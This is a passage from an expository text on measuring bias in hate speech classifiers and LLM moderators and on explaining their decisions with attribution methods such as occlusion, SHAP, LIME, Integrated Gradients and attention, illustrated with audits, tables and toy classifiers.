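If the false positive rate is 4% for one group and 10% for another, the average is 7%. The disparity is the sum of each group's distance from that average, or 3 + 3 = 6 percentage points. With two groups, this equals the difference between their rates. With three groups at 4%, 10% and 10%, the average is 8% and the disparity is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 points, although the largest difference between any two groups is still 6. Disparities are therefore hard to compare when the number of groups differs.

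A second measure, individual unfairness, uses counterfactual pairs: two texts that differ only in the group they mention or the dialect they use. If f is the probability that the model assigns to its original verdict, then

individual unfairness = |f(original text) − average f(versions that mention other groups)|

Suppose a post about Muslims has a hate speech score of 0.62, and the score falls to 0.35 when an auditor replaces "Muslims" with "Christians". The individual unfairness is the difference, 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the change reverses the verdict. A fall from 0.95 to 0.68 would give the same individual unfairness but leave the verdict unchanged, so it makes sense to report how many verdicts change as well.

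A model can look much more biased on one measure than on another. Wang and colleagues compared BERT, an older language model they had fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, with Qwen3-4B, which they simply asked whether a comment was hate speech. All figures are in percentage points.

| Groups | Model | False positive disparity | False negative disparity | Average individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
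| Black, white | BERT | 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Black, white | Qwen3-4B | 7.1 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
| Female, male | BERT | 0.0 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Female, male | Qwen3-4B | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Christian, Muslim, Jewish | BERT | 5.8 | 30.9 | 1.3 |
| Christian, Muslim, Jewish | Qwen3-4B | 21.1 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

Across religious groups, BERT varied mainly in how often it missed toxic comments, while Qwen3-4B varied mainly in how often it flagged harmless ones. BERT's individual unfairness was low even where its false negative disparity was about 31 points. This may be because group error rates compare different texts, and toxic comments about one religion may be harder to detect than those about another.

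*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) shows how much the choice of test texts can affect measured bias. On HateCheck, the language model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the acceptable statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. On sentences that were identical except for the group, the model's false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points above the average for the others. Counterfactual pairs like these remove this kind of distortion, but they can't replace group error rates, because a reclaimed slur often has no equivalent for another group. A test made only of pairs would therefore miss a real source of wrongful removals.

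Chance can also make a system look biased. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test sentences per language, the measured error rates of the best and worst languages differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 sentences each, the difference was 4.6 points. The researchers estimate that an auditor needs about 200 sentences per language to reliably detect one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

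### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues applied several of these measures to services that websites use to moderate text. The customer's software sends text to the service through an API, an interface between programs, and receives scores. They tested Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation API and the now deprecated Perspective API, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They had only black-box access and sent about five million queries between March and August 2024.

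They used four datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long reader comments from news sites, and HateXplain contains short, mostly explicit texts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen, which is partly machine-generated, both focus on stereotypes and implicit hate. Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
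|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% |

Amazon and OpenAI did best overall, while Google's service wrongly flagged at least half of the acceptable texts in each of the three datasets. Perspective's good result on Civil Comments may overstate its accuracy, since Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also published that dataset. On ToxiGen, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of acceptable texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Its AUC was 0.83, so it ranked the texts fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones.

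The services over-moderated content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. In an extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, of which only 200 were toxic. The services under-moderated hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people, as well as implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people.

To separate the effect of identity words from that of the surrounding text, the researchers built almost 35,000 counterfactual pairs, most of them from Dixon and colleagues' sentence templates. Averaged across the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised them by 0.05. Words for Latino people often lowered the score compared with "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test. Google's showed little bias against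 the word "Muslim", even though it had wrongly flagged many texts about Muslims. The researchers could not fully explain this but suggested that other words in those texts may have been responsible.

They also read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives to see what kinds of speech the services misclassified. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% of Perspective's false positives and 27% of Microsoft's. Descriptions of hateful events or views that did not endorse them made up 9% to 35%, depending on the service. Counter-speech, which criticises or opposes hate, as the post about the bus does, made up 6% to 9%. Reclaimed language made up as much as 10% and dialect as much as 7%. Among the false negatives, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, and another 8% to 15% referred to the group by an unusual name that the service did not recognise.

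A platform might not see these error rates, because the datasets contain far more hateful content and difficult cases than an ordinary feed, and a customer can choose its own threshold or add human review. The audit covered only English text, and the providers may have changed their models since 2024. The comparisons between groups are more informative than the absolute rates, especially where the counterfactual pairs confirm them, as they do for LGBTQIA+ people.

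### Bias in LLM moderators

Evidence from 2026 shows that some LLM moderators still judge the same sentence differently depending on the group it names, even though they can follow a written policy. Wang and Song tested four recent models on 325 hateful HateCheck sentences, each in seven versions that named different groups. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on acceptable statements) above 95% on the full test. But Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 sentences about women, or about 9%, compared with an average of about 1% for the other groups. It treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but flagged the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two statements about women.

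The researchers then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A written policy can therefore change a model's decisions without correcting the bias its author meant to address. The sentences were artificial and all four models came from Chinese companies, so the results may not apply to posts on a platform or to other models.

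Reclaimed slurs also remain difficult for classifiers. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general language models and four specialised moderation systems on 300 posts annotated by members of the affected communities. No system reliably agreed with the annotators, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. The specialised systems had no clear advantage, though the comparison is inexact because some of them report only whether a text is unsafe, and the researchers had to count "unsafe" as meaning that the slur was derogatory.

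In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrail models, which screen chatbot inputs and outputs, on sentences from the web. The models flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Llama Guard, for example, flagged 38.1% of mentions of transgender people and 21.5% of mentions of cisgender people. These rates include correct flags, so some of the difference could reflect more harmful content in the sentences about transgender people. In a smaller sample, however, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences in this sample on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure probably overstates the usual error rate.

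Even a careful audit covers only the groups its authors chose. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems and found more consistent verdicts for race, gender and sexual orientation than for groups defined by education, interests or class, according to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication.

### Unknown groups and disputed labels

To compare error rates across groups of speakers, an auditor has to know which group each speaker belongs to. Platforms rarely know a user's ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, and collecting this information would create privacy risks. Researchers can look for users who state their identity, though these users may not be typical, or infer identity from dialect, though the inferences can be wrong.

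Wrong guesses about which group a post comes from tend to hide bias. Suppose a classifier's actual false positive rates are 10% for one group and 4% for another, and one in five of the posts that an auditor assigns to each group comes from the other. If these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's errors, the auditor will measure 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8% for the first group and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2% for the second. The disparity appears to be 3.6 points instead of 6. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem for groups that a text mentions, but they provide little evidence about how a classifier treats the people who write the posts.

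The correct verdict on a post can also depend on who wrote it. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the 300 posts with slurs and asked annotators whether they would report each one if its author belonged to the targeted group, and whether they would if the author didn't. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for an author outside the group. A classifier that doesn't know who wrote a post gives the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong about some posts however well it interprets the text.

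Members of the same community did not agree with each other either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.15 for a slur against LGBTQIA+ people, 0.06 for one against Black people and 0.21 for one against women. The 21 annotators came mostly from networks of AI researchers and do not represent their communities. Still, with so little agreement, a system's failure to match the "community judgment" results partly from how the researchers combined conflicting answers.

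Some apparent errors are disagreements about definitions. All four of Wang and Song's models disagreed with HateCheck's labels on the same 26 statements. Of these, 24 were abuse that did not target a protected group, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels such statements as not hateful, but a platform that bans harassment might well want to remove them. Hartmann and colleagues also disagreed with some labels in their own audit, judging that 7% to 12% of the supposedly missed hate was not hateful.

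Biased labels are worse for an audit than random labeling mistakes, because a classifier can learn the same bias and appear accurate. Suppose 1,000 posts in African American English are acceptable, but annotators wrongly label 80 of them as violating. A classifier trained on similar labels flags those 80 and 20 others, so its actual false positive rate is 10%. An auditor who relies on the annotators' labels counts only 20 mistakes among the 920 posts labeled acceptable and reports a rate of 2.2%.

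## Scoring which words or pixels drove a decision

Engineers can use attribution methods to find out what raised a particular post's score. These methods give each word or pixel a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to the decision, and software usually displays the numbers as colours. On the post about the bus, a moderator might see the slur in dark red and "shouted" in pale pink. Unlike the reason an LLM moderator writes, these numbers are calculated from the model's scores or weights. But there are many attribution methods, and two of them can give very different numbers for the same post.

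Two very small classifiers show where the differences come from. Suppose x₁ is 1 if a post names a particular ethnic group and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the post contains the word "vermin" and 0 otherwise. Classifier A works like the single unit in the earlier example and flags a post only if both words appear, while classifier B flags it if either appears:

A = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

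A post with both words scores 1 on either classifier. But classifier B also flags every harmless post that names the group, so an engineer looking for bias needs an explanation that distinguishes the two classifiers.

### Deleting words and following gradients

The simplest method is occlusion. An engineer deletes one word at a time, or covers one patch of an image, and measures how far the score falls:

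attribution of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

In classifier A, deleting either word lowers the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each word a 1. In classifier B, the remaining word keeps the score at 1, so occlusion gives each word a 0. These values correctly show whether the author could avoid the flag by removing one word. But they are misleading about why classifier B flagged the post, because the two zeros suggest that neither word mattered, when deleting both would lower the score to 0. Occlusion needs only black-box access and 31 queries for a post of 30 words. To detect words that can stand in for each other, as in classifier B, the engineer would also have to delete each of the 435 pairs of words.

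With white-box access, the engineer can calculate a gradient instead. This is the rate at which the score changes when an input changes very slightly:

attribution of input i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

A single backward pass through the network, like those used in training, gives the gradient for every input. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so engineers often multiply each number by its gradient and add up the products to score the word. In the toy case, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, both gradients are 1 for classifier A and 0 for classifier B, the same as with occlusion.

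Classifier B's gradients are zero because its score has already reached the maximum. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function of one input, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x is responsible for the entire output.

Something similar happens in a confident content classifier. The function commonly used to convert the final total into a score s has a slope of s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. The gradients of the score are therefore smallest for the posts that a platform is most likely to remove automatically. Engineers can use the gradient of the total instead, but units in earlier layers can also have slopes near zero.

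### Dividing the score among the words

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path instead of taking one at the end. The engineer first chooses a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of content, such as a black image or a text in which zeros replace each word's numbers. Software then changes the baseline into the actual input in small steps:

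IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, integrated gradients averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path. In the toy case, x₁ and x₂ rise together from 0 to 1. Classifier A's gradients are 0 in the first half of the path and 1 in the second, and classifier B's are the reverse. Both average 0.5, so each word gets a score of 0.5 from both classifiers.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score. This makes them easy to read as shares of the score, but the shares depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels always get an attribution of zero. This would be a serious flaw when explaining why a network flagged a black symbol on a white background.

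SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the members of a group. Imagine adding the words of a post one by one, in every possible order, and noting how much each word raises the score when it joins. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders. For n words,

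φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words and f(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. In classifier A, the first word to join adds 0 and the second adds 1. In classifier B, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so again each gets 0.5 from both classifiers.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and a base value. Words absent from the input get an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that a word's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other words are present, that word's attribution does not fall.

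These properties guarantee a consistent division of the score, but they don't help the engineer with the toy case. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both return 0.5 and 0.5 for classifier A, whose decision reverses when one word is removed, and for classifier B, whose decision stays the same. The engineer couldn't tell from those scores alone that classifier B flags every post that names the group.

The two methods agree here because the words play identical roles, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that the methods can differ. For the score min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. The researchers call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective".

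Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of the words, which takes too long for most posts, so software estimates them from a sample of subsets. The software also has to represent a word as absent. It can delete the word, replace it with material from other posts regardless of the remaining words, or use the remaining words to infer what would usually appear with them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the last two methods give the same results only when the features are statistically independent, which words in a post are not.

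Suppose a classifier flags posts that contain a certain insult and ignores everything else. In the test data, half of the posts contain the insult, and a harmless dialect word occurs in exactly the same posts. A post with both words scores 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and the explanation software divides that 0.5 between the two words. If the software fills in missing words independently of the ones present, the insult gets 0.5 and the dialect word gets 0. If it infers missing words from the ones present, the dialect word alone implies the insult, so each word gets 0.25. An engineer could then wrongly conclude that the classifier penalises the dialect.

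### Fitting a simple model around one post

LIME, a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates a complicated model with a linear one that only has to be accurate near a single post. Software deletes random selections of words, often thousands of times, and records the score of each variation z. It then finds the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

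where zᵢ is 1 if word i is still there. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives less influence to variations at a greater distance D from the original post, and the engineer chooses how quickly it declines by setting σ. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the attributions. To keep the explanation readable, LIME uses only a small number of words.

The toy case has four variations. Suppose the full post has a weight of 1 in the fit, each version with one word 0.5, and the empty post 0.1. The best fit then gives each word a score of 0.8 in classifier A and 0.2 in classifier B, so LIME tells the classifiers apart. But this result depends on σ. If all four variations have equal weight, each word scores 0.5 in both classifiers. If the empty post has no weight, the scores are the same as with occlusion. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting that makes this kind of fit produce Shapley values, and their Kernel SHAP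 method uses it to estimate those values with black-box access.

| Method | Each word in classifier A | Each word in classifier B | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | Black-box |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | White-box |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | White-box |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | Black-box |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.8 | 0.2 | Black-box |

Even a rough attribution can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The high test accuracy hid this fault because the test data had the same headers.

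For images, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which limits what it can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of particular patches can't explain the label.

### The dispute over attention weights

Many language models contain their own set of numbers that look like attributions. An attention layer combines information from different words by taking a weighted average:

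αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sₖ), output = Σ αₜhₜ

Here hₜ is the list of activations at word t, sₜ is a relevance score that the network calculates, and the attention weights αₜ add up to 1. These weights are convenient to display as an explanation because they require no extra calculation.

One reason for caution about attention weights is that two classifiers can have identical weights and still make different decisions, as the toy case shows. Suppose each word has an activation of 1 if present and 0 if absent, and both positions get an attention weight of 0.5. The weighted average is 1 with both words and 0.5 with one. Classifier A flags averages above 0.75, so it flags only text with both words, while classifier B flags averages above 0.25, so either word is enough. The classifiers differ only in the threshold applied after the attention layer.

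Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. They measured how closely attention weights and gradients agreed in ranking words, on a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was about 0.37 for film reviews and around 0.1 for newsgroup posts. They also searched for different attention weights that would leave the output unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but another set that emphasised "was" produced the same score of 0.01.

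In a simpler network that processed each word separately, agreement with gradients was about 0.65 for both kinds of text. A likely reason is that in a recurrent network, the activations at "waste" already contain information about the surrounding words, so a high attention weight at that position doesn't mean the word itself was important.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights separately for each text after training, so no actual network produced the alternatives. They managed to train complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights, though the weights couldn't move as far as in the earlier experiment. They then gave different sets of weights to a simple network that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, it reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original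 weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words matter.

For content decisions, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as one plausible explanation, but they agree that their alternative networks should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. In practice, it is easy to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people found trained attention weights sensible 93.3% of the time, yet finding the most influential word using the weights took about 17 attempts on average, more than with random guessing.

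Current language models have far more sets of attention weights. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model, has 672 (24 in each of its 28 layers), and there is no obvious way to combine them into one number per word. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly increased the attention that four such models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. This had no effect on predictions in two models, a mixed effect in a third and possibly a harmful effect in the fourth. Their other experiments indicated that these words do help the models, so the words' influence probably comes from the activations at those positions rather than from the amount of attention they receive. The researchers verified the increase only over short distances, and none of the models was a moderation system.

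### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the toy case reflects a general weakness of methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's score minus its average score on the baseline. Linearity means that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the entire model.

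This causes trouble even with a single feature. Suppose a classifier's score depends only on the share of capital letters in a post. A user's post with 50% capitals scores 0.7, and the baseline, a post with none, scores 0.1. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.6, the difference between the two scores, however the classifier scores other shares of capitals. In one classifier, the score might rise steadily with the share of capitals, so using slightly fewer would lower it. In another, it might peak at 0.9 for posts with 40% capitals and be falling by 50%, so using slightly fewer would raise it.

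Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. They need two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.
- The possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

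Under these assumptions, for every attribution value and every pattern of behaviour near the input, some model has both. Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has, for instance whether its score rises or falls with the feature. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the model has the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability when it has the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

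specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee anything better.

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from attribution results. Sarpong and Commey aren't quite right to summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity.

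The theorem also has limits. It is a worst-case result over all the models in a class, so attributions could still be informative about the networks that training produces. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, and it doesn't cover LIME or gradients. Gradients do detect whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. The theorem is stated for continuous features, such as the brightness of a pixel, so it doesn't directly cover words, which are either present or absent. However, classifiers A and B show that complete attributions can mislead for words too.

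To see whether the problem occurs in trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues tested five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They checked whether attributions showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method did about as well as random guessing. They didn't test text, so it is unclear how bad the problem is for hate speech classifiers.

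Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining a precise question and querying the model repeatedly until the answer is clear. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can move the score by at least 0.01, and the score can't change faster than the feature. Each random query then has at least a 40% chance of revealing the effect if it exists, so five queries will find it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, such as ten pixels that contain a watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 queries are needed to detect an effect more than 90% of the time.

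Many questions about content decisions are much easier to answer. Four queries, one for each combination of the two words, reveal everything about how classifiers A and B behave. If the woman who posted about the bus asks whether the platform would have removed her post without the slur, one query is enough to answer her. An auditor can run a counterfactual pair to test whether naming a different group would change the verdict. Repeated queries measure the network's behaviour directly, but they do not explain how it reached its decision.

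### SHAP on a harmful-content classifier

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to a realistic moderation model. They trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on 20,000 reader comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on another 4,000:

| | Flagged as toxic | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic | 196 | 120 |
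| Labelled acceptable | 118 | 3,566 |

The classifier was right about 3,762 comments, or 94%, but a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 92% of them. The classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the acceptable ones. Dhara and Sheth see no bias towards over-flagging or under-flagging because they compare the numbers of the two kinds of error, which are almost equal, rather than the rates.

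SHAP usually concentrated attribution on a few explicit insults or emotional words. In correctly flagged comments, this made the explanations easy to accept. In false positives, SHAP often highlighted a single swear word or political term that wasn't abusive in context, as in a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". In toxic comments that the classifier missed, attributions were weak and scattered, which the researchers link to indirect or implied toxicity.

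Integrated Gradients spread the attribution over more words. For a comment that the classifier confidently and correctly judged acceptable, the three highest attributions went to "away", "war" and "to". Dhara and Sheth interpret the wider spread as greater sensitivity to context, with a less clear explanation as the trade-off. That is possible, but "to" may also have scored high because of the baseline or the path, and the study's results can't show which explanation is correct.

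The researchers read selected cases and did not measure faithfulness. Their findings suggest that the classifier overreacts to individual words, which is consistent with errors that audits have found in other systems. But SHAP might concentrate its attributions on individual words even for a classifier that uses context well. An engineer could check by deleting the highlighted word from each false positive and counting how many verdicts change. The researchers also did not examine whether attributions reveal bias against particular groups, which others have tested.

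### Testing the attributions themselves

Repeating an attribution calculation should at least give roughly the same result. LIME draws its variations at random, so two runs on the same post can highlight different words. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because variations further from the original post count less, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Engineers can reduce the noise by drawing more samples, but this doesn't correct a poor choice of σ.

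Different methods also give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The typical correlation between two methods' rankings of the same features was below 0.5. A platform could therefore choose, even unintentionally, the method whose explanations look most reasonable.

A reasonable-looking explanation is weak evidence of what a network has learned, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed with image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working backwards, and recalculated the attributions at each stage. If attributions reflect what the network learned, they should change drastically when the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradients did change, but guided backpropagation,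 which discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture for a random network as for a trained one. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

The signs of the Integrated Gradients attributions changed almost immediately as the researchers randomised the network's layers, but people could still recognise the bird from the original photograph in the attributions after many layers were random. This is because Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the shape of the input remains visible even if the gradients are random.

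Later work weakened the case against guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed on these images because they highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and gave visibly different results for networks with random weights. The paper still holds that an explanation must depend on the model, but finds that this test gives no reason to prefer either method. Passing also doesn't show that an attribution is correct, since it can change with the weights and still be wrong about which word mattered.

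Tests of faithfulness change the input and compare the effect with the attributions. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses two common measures, which can be written as

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highest-scoring words)

sufficiency gap = f(x) − f(the highest-scoring words alone)

Faithful attributions should have high comprehensiveness and a small sufficiency gap, but the results depend on how many words the engineer selects. With one word from the toy post, classifier A scores 1 on both measures, so its attribution passes the comprehensiveness test and fails the sufficiency test. Classifier B scores 0 on both, so its attribution fails the first test and passes the second. With both words, the attributions pass both tests for both classifiers but still don't distinguish A from B.

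Deleting words can also create text unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a score may fall simply because the network has never seen such an input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The attribution must predict the effects of a specified set of changes within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for those changes. An ordinary content classifier may not meet the second condition if it was never trained on posts with missing words.

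Attribution methods did poorly in a recent test that intervened inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features instead of words and compared the scores with the effects of strengthening or weakening those features. Scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect. They had no significant correlation with its direction, so they did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

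These tests also assume that nobody has tried to make the attributions misleading, but a developer can train a model so that its attributions hide its use of sensitive features.

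## Using explanations to find and correct bias

An engineer who suspects that a classifier penalises posts for naming a group can look at the attributions of identity words such as "Muslim" or "gay". Large attributions would suggest bias. This check could easily fail, because SHAP gave the group name the same attribution in classifier A, which allows harmless posts about the group, as in classifier B, which flags all of them. Wang and colleagues tested this check on trained hate speech models, using 16 variants of attribution methods.

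### Finding biased verdicts

The researchers used reader comments from two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. The comments mentioned Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. The researchers left out comments with slurs for these groups, because a slur can be a legitimate reason to label a comment toxic. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa and prompted three newer language models from the Llama and Qwen families.

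For each verdict, the researchers calculated the individual unfairness, which is how much the model's probability changes when the comment names a different group. They also calculated the model's reliance on identity words, which is the largest attribution, positive or negative, of any identity word in the comment. If attributions reveal bias, verdicts with high reliance should also have high individual unfairness. To test this, they measured the absolute value of the correlation between the two, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

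The table shows some of the results for race in Civil Comments. The last column is comprehensiveness, the faithfulness test that removes the highest-scoring words. A higher number means a more faithful attribution.

| Attribution variant | Correlation with unfairness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
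| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.2 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, norm | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.7 |
| Gradient, norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested | 16.1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 6.0 |

Several variants tracked biased verdicts, and occlusion and the norm-based variants were the most dependable across models and groups. Gradient methods give a separate attribution to each of the numbers that represent a word, and software then combines these attributions by taking their mean or their norm. Attributions of 3 and −3 have a mean of 0, as though the word had no influence, but their norm, √(3² + 3²), is about 4.2. In BERT, using the norm instead of the mean was enough to raise the correlation for gradients from 0.06 to 0.50. Someone looking for bias mainly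 needs to know that an identity word matters, and the norm shows that even if the method gets the direction wrong.

Even the best correlations leave much of the variation in individual unfairness unexplained. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of it, and a correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10%.

A method's faithfulness did not determine how well it detected bias, so an engineer can't choose a bias detector by its faithfulness score. DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the layers of the network, was the most faithful method for BERT but only moderately good at finding biased verdicts. Occlusion without signs was among the least faithful and the best at finding them. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Faithfulness tests cover all the words in a comment, while bias detection depends only on the identity words. The tests also mask words, while the measure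 of individual unfairness compares one group's name with another's.

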